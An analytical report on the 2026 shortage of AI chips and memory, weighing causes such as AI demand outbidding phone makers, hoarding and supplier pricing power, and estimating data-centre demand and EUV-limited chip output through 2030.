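With less than a month of the year left, Patel's figure for 2026 looks far too low. SemiAnalysis's own written analysis from the same month was much closer, with a base case of a 10–15% decline in consumer shipments. For Patel's 2027 figure to be right, phone sales would have to roughly halve in a single year. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects a decline about half as large as IDC does, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). But IDC has repeatedly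 lowered its 2027 forecast, so it may revise the current figure of 953 million again.

Fewer phone sales could mean that buyers balked at the price rather than that memory ran out. Retail phone sales during the autumn shopping festivals fell 22% in China and 30% in India. Cristiano Amon, the head of the phone-chip company Qualcomm, said in February that the problem was availability and "not just the price", as quoted by Savov in *Smartphone market to shrink 13% due to memory chip crisis, says IDC*. Amon had an interest in blaming memory for weak sales of Qualcomm's own chips. Whether the cause was price or availability, AI customers have outbid phone buyers for the same DRAM.

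### How much the lost phones free for AI

Lost phone sales help AI only if factories can use the same wafers to make accelerator parts. For logic chips, Chiam and colleagues estimate a gain of 700,000 Rubin GPUs if accelerators get a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers. If accelerators got only 5%, the gain would be about 100,000 Rubins or 300,000 TPUv7s.

But a 25% fall in phone sales could free far less than 25% of those wafers. Only iPhones and expensive Android phones use N3, and the lost sales are of cheap phones, which mostly use older processes. Accelerator makers would benefit more from expensive phones moving to N2, which would free N3 wafers without any loss of phone sales. Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is already speeding up that move.

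For memory, they estimate that a 50% cut in consumer devices would free about 55 billion gigabits, or 14% of total DRAM demand in 2026, and a 10% cut about 3%. Because the amount freed is proportional to the cut, these estimates imply that consumer devices use about 28% of DRAM. In the interview, Patel put the share at more than half. He may have been including NAND, a larger share of which goes to phones and PCs, but the two figures are hard to reconcile even though they come from the same firm in the same month.

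Patel also explained why the proportional method overestimates how much memory is freed. When phone sales halve, most of the lost phones are cheap, and cheap phones have less memory. For example, a hypothetical market of 60 cheap phones with 4 GB each and 40 expensive ones with 12 GB each uses 720 GB. If 45 cheap and 5 expensive phones disappear, sales halve, but only 240 GB is freed, a third of the total. However, phone makers have also cut the memory in some of the models they still sell, which frees DRAM that a count of lost phones would miss.

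IDC forecasts that in 2027 phone shipments will be 25% below their 2025 level and PC shipments 23% below. That is close to a SemiAnalysis scenario in which a 25% cut in consumer devices would free about 3.5 billion GB of DRAM. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM, which takes as much wafer area as about 1,150 GB of ordinary DRAM if HBM needs four times the area per GB. Each Rubin also needs about 770 GB of ordinary memory, half of what Nvidia attaches to each Vera processor, because each Vera serves two GPUs. The freed DRAM would therefore be enough for around 1.8 million Rubins, or fewer allowing for the uneven losses.

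The phones' N3 wafers probably couldn't match even the reduced figure, so logic would limit the gain. Not all of the DRAM would be extra supply, either. Chiam and colleagues believe Samsung's production plans for 2026 already allowed for a 10–15% fall in consumer shipments, and they expect its rivals' plans did too.

### GPU rents, packaging prices and delivery times

Newer chips should push down the rent of an old GPU, so a rise suggests that supply is short. By Patel's estimate, an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and rented for around $2 an hour in 2024. If cloud companies could buy as many new GPUs as they liked, Blackwell's better performance per dollar would have lowered the H100's rent to about $1 by 2026, and Rubin's would lower it to about $0.70. But Patel said in March that some AI companies had signed two- to three-year deals at up to $2.40. At $2.40,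 over 40% of the rent is margin. Chiam and colleagues asked every smaller cloud provider they knew for a small cluster, and none had one available.

Many companies rent out H100s, so the rents are hard to attribute to a powerful seller. They are weaker evidence of a shortage of chips in particular, because an H100 that is already running comes with a building and a power supply, and the renter may be paying for those. The $2.40 figure is also the top of a range of private deals that outsiders can't check, and it dates from before Nvidia booked any Rubin sales. A fall in H100 rents as Rubin arrives in volume would be an early sign that the shortage was easing.

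TSMC's prices have moved much less. In October 2026 the company was considering raising CoWoS packaging prices by up to 20%, according to supply-chain sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. TSMC has not confirmed this. The same report forecasts that advanced wafer prices will rise 5–10% in 2027. It also forecasts premiums for customers who want more than their allocation, which could raise some costs by as much as 25%.

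These increases are tiny next to the quadrupling of memory prices, but they are a poor measure of the shortage of logic chips because TSMC rations wafers among its customers instead of letting the price rise until demand matches supply. Waiting times and refused orders are better evidence of how severe the shortage is, and the premium for extra wafers is a better guide than the standard price to what a scarce wafer is worth.

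Tom's Hardware reports that chipmaking tools now take up to eight months to deliver, compared with three to six before. TSMC has reportedly stopped bargaining over this year's tools and ordered them at existing prices, which suggests that it values early delivery more than a discount. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said that by July the company's expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times the original estimate. Testing has also slowed output, because a Blackwell GPU takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

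Broadcom, a TSMC customer, described the same limits in March. Natarajan Ramachandran, a product director there, said that TSMC was reaching its production limits and that this had "choked the supply chain in 2026", according to Capacity's *AI chip demand continues to strain big tech supply chains* (2026). He said that a few years earlier he would have called TSMC's capacity infinite. He also reported shortages of lasers and of the circuit boards in optical links, which a new chip factory would not fix.

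Later evidence partly supports him. TSMC still could not meet demand in October, but Broadcom's TPU shipments had grown by an estimated 65% in the third quarter, so TSMC's limited supply has slowed Broadcom's growth without stopping it.

### Hoarding, double ordering and pricing power

Buyers who stockpile or order more than they need, and sellers who hold back supply, can also raise prices and lengthen waiting times. All three happened to some extent in 2026.

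Stockpiling was clearest at the start. IDC (2026) reported in February that PC and phone makers had rushed out products in the last quarter of 2025 to get ahead of memory price rises, and that PC makers were still doing so in 2026. Buying early reduces later demand, so prices should have eased once the rush was over. Instead, they rose by 47% in the second quarter, so device makers' stockpiling is unlikely to have been the main cause of the increases.

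Cloud companies may be hoarding too. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that some have secured chips before they had the electricity to run them. These purchases still use up wafers, so they create a shortage for everyone else, but they make the need for computing look greater than it is. The share of delivered accelerators that are switched on would be a better guide to that need.

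Double ordering is harder to detect. A company that needs 100 chips and expects to receive two-thirds of its order will ask for 150, and may ask two suppliers. Orders then grow faster than companies' needs, and fall suddenly when supply improves. Phone makers' N3 orders were certainly too high in March, when they still assumed phone sales would grow by a few per cent in 2026. The near-doubling of TSMC's equipment estimate also partly fits this pattern. Hou said the company had never seen demand change so much or so often in 30 years.

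Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server DRAM early in this year's fourth quarter, and American ones took most of the memory this released, according to TrendForce's research in 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*. If most orders had been padding, the released memory should have been hard to sell. This is the best evidence against double ordering as the main explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the American companies may be over-ordering themselves. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that they had already ordered more than their long-term contracts covered in the third quarter. Data on cancellations and cancellation penalties would settle the matter, but companies rarely publish either.

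The most serious alternative explanation for memory prices is that sellers have the power to raise them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron took 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, and IDC expects memory makers' revenue to grow four- to fivefold in 2026. According to industry sources in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), the leading makers were restricting shipments, and their supply would shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. Suppliers also shipped fewer bits of phone memory in the third quarter while its price rose.

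TrendForce, however, expects total DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow in the fourth quarter. Both claims can be true only if Han's sources meant the memory left for buyers without long-term contracts. That seems likely, because such contracts and other AI orders have tied up about half of capacity. Shipments also seem to have grown in the third quarter. DRAM revenue rose 24.5%, so if prices rose by the 13–18% that TrendForce had forecast, makers shipped about 6–10% more bits. This estimate is rough because a shift towards HBM would also raise revenue per bit.

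If sellers were creating a shortage, they would probably ship fewer bits in total and leave some of their lines idle. If AI customers were outbidding everyone else, factories would be full but would ship fewer bits for phones and more for servers. The available figures fit the second pattern better, though reliable data on how fully the memory factories are running would be stronger evidence. The three companies could still be happy to expand slowly, but that kind of pricing power would show up in the pace of factory construction from 2027 onwards, not in this year's shipments.

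The timing of the eventual fall in prices will also help to tell the explanations apart. In TrendForce's base case, ordinary DRAM prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028, as new capacity opens and server shipments grow more slowly. In its pessimistic case, server makers cut their orders, companies throughout the industry run down their stocks, and prices start to fall in the last quarter of 2027. If prices fell before much new capacity had opened, while data centres were still adding servers at the same rate, stockpiles and padded orders would be the most likely explanation.

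## How fast data-centre demand is growing: projections for training and inference

High prices and long waits show that buyers wanted more AI hardware in 2026 than factories could make. Demand in 2030 is harder to estimate, partly because published growth rates measure different things. Some measure the computing used to train the largest model, some the total computing power of AI chips, and others companies' spending on data centres.

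### Three growth rates

Training runs have grown fastest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The older figure of about fourfold a year is the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2010. Evidence for the past year is thin because the leading labs disclose little. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary is still xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

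Spending has grown much more slowly. Epoch AI found in May that the large cloud companies' capital spending was rising by about 70% a year. Growth has since sped up. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest training runs | 5-fold | since 2020 |
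| Computing power of all installed AI chips | 2.6-fold | mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Capital spending of four cloud companies | 1.8-fold | third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 |

Computing power has grown faster than spending mostly because chips have improved. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If capital spending grows 1.7-fold in a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, the computing power sold should grow about 2.5-fold, which is what Epoch AI finds. The match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings. The same calculation would be misleading for 2026, when much of the extra money went on higher memory prices.

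The number of chips sold grows more slowly than their total computing power. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites research finding that performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers rose about 1.6-fold a year. If AI chips in general improve at that rate, selling 2.5 times as much computing power each year takes about 1.6 times as many chips. Wafer demand would grow somewhat faster than the number of chips if the chips also got larger.

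### How Epoch AI extends the trends to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects trends in training, investment, data, hardware and energy. It measures how fast each has grown, looks for the causes, and assumes that the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it can't. It projects that training the largest models of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ operations, roughly 1,000 times as many as the largest models took when the report appeared. (Fourfold annual growth for five years gives a factor of 1,024.) The hardware for such a training run would cost about $200 billion and could draw 10 gigawatts.

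The projection assumes that more computing will keep making models better, that the algorithms for using it already exist or will be found in time, and, most importantly, that investors will keep funding it. Epoch AI supports this last assumption by pointing to AI developers' revenue, which had been growing two- to threefold a year, fast enough to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. It names three developments that could break the trend: a change in investors' mood or in regulation, a shortage of chips or power, and AI that automates much of AI research, which would speed up growth.

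Because a chip shortage is one of the listed exceptions, the extrapolation isn't evidence that there will be enough chips. It estimates what developers would buy if enough were available. But the trends are based on purchases, which can't exceed supply, so they understate how fast demand grew in years when chips were short.

### Why training runs can outgrow the supply of chips

The computing in the largest training run depends on how many AI chips exist, how good they are, how long the run lasts and what share of the chips it uses. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the growth splits roughly like this:

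5 ≈ 1.6 (more chips) × 1.6 (better chips) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.4 (larger share)

The first two factors come from the estimates above, and Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The last factor accounts for the remaining growth. Only the first requires factories to produce more, so training can grow fivefold while chip output grows 1.6-fold.

The last two factors can't grow forever. Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first. If the trend continues, runs would reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. If so, this source of growth may already have stopped.

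The share of the world's AI computing power that a single frontier training run can use has a harder limit. *AI in 2030* estimates that share at about 2.5%. If that was the figure for 2025 and runs keep getting longer until 2027, it would be about 5% in 2027. It would then have to double every year, to 10% in 2028, 20% in 2029, 41% in 2030 and 82% in 2031. In 2032 a single run would need more chips than the world had.

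A lab would run short of chips years before that, because it can use only its own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. By 2028 or 2029, a single training run would take up that much, leaving nothing for the lab's customers.

Labs can delay this by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and they have been doing so. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with roughly threefold for the world in 2025. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined share of 20% and keep growing a third faster than everyone else, which doubles their share in two and a half years and brings it to about 80% within five.

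After that, their growth would depend on total chip production. To sustain fourfold annual growth while chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, the industry would have to raise its spending 2.7-fold every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI speeds up the economy dramatically. If spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, but chipmakers would not need to expand their factories for AI.

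### From users and agents to chips

A lab trains each model once, but the computing needed for inference rises with every use. Labs can trade one for the other to some extent, because a better-trained model needs less computing to give an equally good answer. *AI in 2030* gives the example of a lab that uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference, and could get the same results with 10 units of each, about a fifth of the total. Labs therefore have a reason to expand both together, and Epoch AI expects both to grow four- to fivefold a year at the leading labs. Inference has accounted for 60–80% of the computing in the allocations Epoch AI collected.

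The number of chips needed for inference is, roughly,

chips = users × tasks per user × tokens per task ÷ tokens per chip

where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The number of users is the best known of these quantities and probably the least useful. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), by its finance chief Sarah Friar, puts the company's active users at over a billion, which leaves limited room for growth. Tokens per task can still rise enormously, because an agent that writes software or does research works through many steps for each request.

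Token prices give a rough idea of how many chips inference needs. OpenAI charges $1.20 per million output tokens for a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna. At that price, an H100 that rents for $2.40 an hour has to produce 2 million tokens an hour to cover its rent, ignoring what customers pay for input. At that rate, about 42,000 H100s could serve a billion people who each used 2,000 output tokens a day. If a tenth of those people also had agents producing a million tokens a day each, the agents would need about 2 million H100s. The usage figures are invented, and larger models and busy hours would raise both totals, but the gap between the totals shows why a forecast based on user numbers could be wrong by a factor of 50.

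Inside OpenAI, agents already produce 99.8% of output tokens each week. An AI lab's staff are not typical users, so this indicates what heavy use looks like but not how soon others will reach it.

Without token counts for the whole industry, it is more practical to estimate inference demand from revenue. Patel did this for Anthropic in March. The company's annual revenue was rising by as much as $6 billion a month, and at that pace it would add about $60 billion in ten months. At Anthropic's reported profit margins, the computing needed to serve those customers would cost about $40 billion. Renting a gigawatt costs around $10 billion a year, so Anthropic would need 4 more gigawatts for inference alone, or about 1.4 to 1.7 million Blackwell GPUs. The margin is the weakest part of the estimate, because the same revenue would need less hardware if Anthropic charged more or served each customer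 with fewer chips.

### What the cloud companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. With SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the total is as much as $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Forecasts for 2027 are higher but imply slower growth. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in total, an increase of about 37%. Bank of America's estimate for the large cloud companies is up to $1.16 trillion, as reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). S&P Global expects over $1.3 trillion from six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, according to Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). SpaceX, which accounts for a lot of the difference, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, more than three times as much as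 in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

Capital spending is an imperfect guide to how many chips companies want in a given year, because some of it prepares for chips they will need later. In the third quarter, Google spent about 35% of its technical infrastructure money on data centres and 65% on servers and networking. Patel says a big part of Google's 2026 budget is for turbine deposits for 2028 and 2029 and for buildings that will open in 2027.

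### What the labs and their suppliers are planning for

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Patel expects it to have over 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 12 by the end of 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Patel expected Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts this year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a much larger aim. In *Abundant Intelligence*, he describes a "factory" that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He gives no date, saying only that it will take years. The interviewer in Patel's interview mentions the 2030 date often attached to this aim. A gigawatt a week would be 52 gigawatts a year, or about 19 to 22 million Blackwell-class GPUs. If OpenAI adds 6 gigawatts in 2027, it would have to double its additions every year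 to reach that rate by 2030.

The cost per gigawatt would also have to fall. Altman hoped to build each gigawatt for around $20 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend*, while the deals OpenAI had already signed came to $1.4 trillion for about 30 gigawatts, or $47 billion each. Building 52 gigawatts a year would cost about $1 trillion at $20 billion each, but $2.4 trillion at $47 billion each. The aim is best read as the ambition of someone who is raising money, and is a poor basis for a demand forecast.

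Working from the supply chain, DIGITIMES expects shipments of 26 million high-end data-centre accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, according to 聯合新聞網. That year's shipments alone would exceed the roughly 20 million AI chips in all data centres in mid-2026.

The figure of 26 million chips looks high next to the spending forecasts. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion. A gigawatt holds 360,000 to 420,000 Blackwell GPUs, so each GPU costs roughly $120,000 to $140,000, including its share of the building, power and networking. At those prices, 26 million would cost over $3 trillion, more than twice what S&P expects the six largest buyers to spend. Many of the 26 million will be cheaper chips that use less power, such as Google's TPUs, and smaller cloud companies and Chinese buyers will pay for some. But even if all buyers together spent $2 trillion, the average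 cost per chip would have to fall to about $77,000. Either spending will be well above forecast, or suppliers are planning for more chips than customers can install in 2027.

Altman has warned about the second possibility. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, he says that several chipmakers are counting on the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to buy huge volumes. Anyone who adds up the chipmakers' plans may therefore count the same demand two or three times. He also says that supply is behind demand for now.

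### Reasons growth could slow

The most developed case for a slowdown is a 2025 Epoch AI essay on lead times, the time between planning a project and using the result. It argues that investors don't know how much money larger AI systems will make, so they prefer to pay for one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each step takes longer than the last because larger projects need things that take longer to build.

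| What a lab needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

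Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year of delay. When Epoch AI's essay was written, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but the delays would push this back to around 2035. The estimate is uncertain, as the same essay elsewhere puts the delay at eight months, and Epoch AI considers four months plausible.

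So far, investors have not behaved this way. Capital spending sped up in 2026, and companies have committed money long before they could see the returns. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Some projects have also moved faster than Epoch AI expected. In its essay, Epoch AI gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data centre, but in its November figures it projects that Hyperion will be running the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

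The physical part of the argument has held up better. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because outside companies delivered computing capacity late, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

Finance now looks like the more immediate limit. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). It was the first time since at least 2011 that they had outspent their cash flow. They also sold $218 billion of bonds over those months. S&P doesn't expect cash flow after investment to recover until 2029 for the six companies it covers.

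From here on, spending can grow much faster than profits only if lenders and shareholders fund the difference. Smaller cloud companies are more exposed than the largest ones. CoreWeave, one of Microsoft's suppliers, paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, and its shares have fallen by a third this year. Oracle has said its capital spending will peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網.

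How long the investment lasts depends on whether customers pay for what the chips produce. Google's management has admitted that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. But OpenAI's business grew by 70% between the second and third quarters, Friar said in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. She was raising money at the time, but growth that fast makes it unlikely that adoption is stalling, at least among businesses, where she said demand had doubled.

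### Whether efficiency reduces the need for chips

Better algorithms let the same chips do more. OpenAI cut the cost of serving its models by 20% by using GPT-5.6 Sol to improve its software. Better handling of the model's working notes let Sol score almost three times as high on one reasoning test with a sixth of the output tokens. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If AI use stayed the same, gains like these would quickly shrink demand for chips. Small, efficient models could move some of the work onto phones and PCs.

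The usual reply is that people use more of something when it gets cheaper, which economists call a rebound effect. Chip demand rises only if use grows by more than efficiency does. If OpenAI's 20% saving came entirely from using fewer chips per token, the same chips could produce 25% more tokens, so use would have to grow by more than 25% to require more hardware.

OpenAI makes this argument itself, but its evidence is weak. The company cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, and Friar's essay appeared the next day, too early to show any effect. OpenAI's 70% growth in the third quarter came mostly after the cut, but better models and new customers could also explain it. A fairer test would be whether the number of tokens customers bought grew more for Luna after the cut than for a model whose price stayed the same.

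GPU rents are better evidence, because no AI lab controls them. Epoch AI reports that they rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Patel points out that an H100 can produce more and better tokens with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4. If this efficiency were reducing the need for chips, the H100's rent should have fallen, so use has grown faster than efficiency so far.

The rents don't show how much of the growth in AI use comes from lower prices and how much from better models. If people are using more AI mainly because it can do more, efficiency gains would start to reduce chip demand once models stopped improving. If they are using more mainly because it is cheaper, demand could keep rising even then.

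### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of data-centre demand have mostly been too low. The consulting firm Bain (2024) called it reasonable to assume that demand for data-centre GPUs would double by 2026. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest cloud companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has roughly tripled in two years. If Epoch AI's trend held, the computing power of the chips sold has grown about sixfold.

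Bain did much better on components. It expected that packaging capacity would need to almost triple by 2026. If TSMC meets analysts' expectations for this December, its packaging capacity will have grown about 2.7-fold since the end of 2024. Bain also correctly identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the largest supply risks.

*AI in 2030* was too cautious as well. It projected that installed computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year, but it has grown at least 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's share price made sense if the company's annual revenue grew to about $200 billion, and Nvidia took in $107.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even the cloud companies underestimated their own spending, and they now plan to spend 13–16% more in 2026 than they planned in January.

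All these forecasts were made during a boom, so they provide little evidence of how well anyone would predict a downturn. Bain's scenario for phones and PCs is the exception, because those markets did turn down. In that scenario, people replaced their devices sooner to get AI features, and PC sales grew by 31% and phone sales by 15% between 2023 and 2026. Instead, the memory shortage has cut sales of both. Bain had treated AI in data centres and AI in devices as two sources of extra demand for chips, but data centres have grown partly by taking supply away from devices.

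## How much chip output could grow by 2030: estimates from factories and tools

To estimate how much AI hardware factories could make, analysts find the input whose supply grows most slowly and divide that supply by the amount each unit of hardware needs. The result is an upper limit, because a shortage of any other input could reduce output further. For 2030, analysts usually choose the EUV tool, a machine that prints the finest layers of a chip with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these tools, which cost $300–400 million each.

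### From EUV tools to gigawatts

Patel went through this calculation in his March interview. By Patel's estimate, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin hardware takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. An N3 wafer goes through lithography about 70 times. Each time, a machine shines a pattern onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating, and about 20 of those patterns need EUV. The N3 wafers alone therefore need

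55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes

where a pass is one exposure of one whole wafer. The N5 and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A tool that processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time can do

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

so making a gigawatt of hardware a year takes about 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV tools. Patel expected ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to around 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts a year, almost four times Altman's target of a gigawatt a week. Patel puts the amount installed in 2026 at 20 to 30 gigawatts.

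The wafer figures are consistent with SemiAnalysis's other work. At 156,000 N3 wafers per million Rubin GPUs, 55,000 wafers are enough for about 350,000, a plausible number for a gigawatt. Patel counts only the power that reaches the servers, and cooling and other losses add 20–30%.

His totals also imply that each DRAM wafer needs four or five EUV passes. That is far fewer than a logic wafer needs, but there are so many DRAM wafers that memory accounts for about 40% of all passes.

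### Which assumptions matter most

Patel's estimate of 75 wafers an hour is cautious. ASML rates its current model at 230, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Gigawatts a year in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None (Patel's figures) | 200 |
| Tools process 230 wafers an hour | about 610 |
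| Half of all EUV passes go to phones, PCs and other uses | 100 |
| A gigawatt needs 2.5 million passes | 160 |
| Only tools delivered before 2030 count | about 170 |
| Tools run 80% of the time | about 180 |
| ASML follows its latest plans, then stays at 110 tools a year | 210–220 |

Tool speed matters most, and the world's wafer output gives a rough check on it. At the end of 2025, factories were making about 4.3 million wafers a year at 3 to 5 nm. At 20 passes each, those wafers needed at most 86 million passes. At 75 wafers an hour, that would occupy about 145 tools, roughly half of those installed, and leave the rest for DRAM, newer processes and development. At 230 an hour, fewer than 50 tools could have done it, which would make it hard to explain why chipmakers own more than 250 and want more. The true average is probably much closer to 75, because a rated speed is a best case and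 many installed tools are older and slower.

The average should rise, though. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, is rated at 260 wafers an hour, and the company also sells upgrades for older machines. Raising the average from 75 to 100 would have the same effect as adding about 230 tools, which is more than ASML expects to make in 2027 and 2028 together.

AI's share of the tools is the next largest uncertainty. Patel's ceiling is based on AI using all of them, which would leave no leading-edge chips for phones or PCs. Even a 50% share would be about four times AI's 2025 share of leading-edge logic wafers.

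Measuring the ceiling in gigawatts also makes it look more flexible than it is. Patel says that AI chips draw about one watt per square millimetre, and that doubling their power draw might make them only 20% faster. A gigawatt of these higher-power chips would need about half as many logic wafers. If the same were true of memory, the tools could support 400 gigawatts a year instead of 200, but the hardware would do only 20% more work.

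More likely values give a lower ceiling. Under ASML's current plans, chipmakers would have about 645 tools at the start of 2030. If half of the tools' capacity went to AI, they could support about 90 gigawatts a year, or about 120 if the average tool became a third faster. Those figures are still three to six times the 2026 level.

### How fast ASML can add tools

ASML (2026) said in July that it could make around 65 standard EUV tools in 2026, planned to add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with 44 in 2025. In March, Patel had expected ASML to reach only a little over 100 by the end of the decade, even with very aggressive expansion, so the company may reach that level about two years earlier than he expected.

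In October ASML said that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). Customers are already placing orders for 2028 and asking about 2029 and 2030, and ASML has finished negotiating higher prices for future tools with its main customers. Both suggest that the demand is real, or at least that chipmakers believe it is, although ASML does benefit when customers fear a shortage and order early.

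Faster growth at ASML would have a limited effect on the 2030 ceiling, because many of the tools in use by then already exist. If output rose another 30% in both 2029 and 2030, the total would reach 840–890 tools and the ceiling 240–254 gigawatts, about a quarter above Patel's figure. Even these estimates are too high, because a tool that leaves the Netherlands in late 2030 would make no chips that year. ASML assembles each tool there, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes and rebuilds it on site, which takes many months.

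ASML can't simply double production because the tool's parts are hard to make. Its light source produces ultraviolet light by hitting each falling droplet of tin with a laser three times. About 18 mirrors, mainly from the German company Zeiss, then direct the light, and a tiny flaw in any of them can ruin the pattern. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make these mirrors. Many of the more than 10,000 companies in ASML's supply chain would also have to expand, but Patel thinks most of them don't yet believe the demand forecasts.

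### Cleanrooms and memory factories

Patel expects EUV tools to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029. He thinks the main limit in 2026 and 2027 is cleanroom space, the factory floor where the air is pure enough to make chips. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, whereas Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months.

ASML's October statement casts some doubt on that order. If chipmakers want more tools in 2027 than ASML can deliver, at least some of them expect to have cleanroom space for the extra tools. Next year, some companies may be short of tools and others short of cleanrooms.

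Either way, reaching the 200-gigawatt ceiling would take a lot more factory space. AI alone would need about 12 million leading-edge logic wafers a year, almost three times the rate at which the world was making them for all purposes at the end of 2025. It would also need 34 million DRAM wafers a year, or 2.8 million a month. If Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron split that equally, each would have to process nearly a million wafers a month for AI.

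The fastest growth in logic capacity is in TSMC's newest process, 2 nm. TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026). That would nearly triple it in two years, but from a low base. Patel says that Apple is taking most of the 2 nm wafers in 2026 and will take close to half in 2027, so accelerators won't get much of the new capacity until 2028. An analyst report in 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* forecasts that the gap between TSMC's supply and its customers' demand will widen to 15–20% in 2027.

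The memory factories due in late 2027 and 2028 will also take time to increase accelerator output. Their owners first have to install and adjust the tools, process the wafers, stack the dies and ship the HBM to the packaging line. A factory that opens at the end of 2027 would probably allow few extra accelerators to be made before the second half of 2028.

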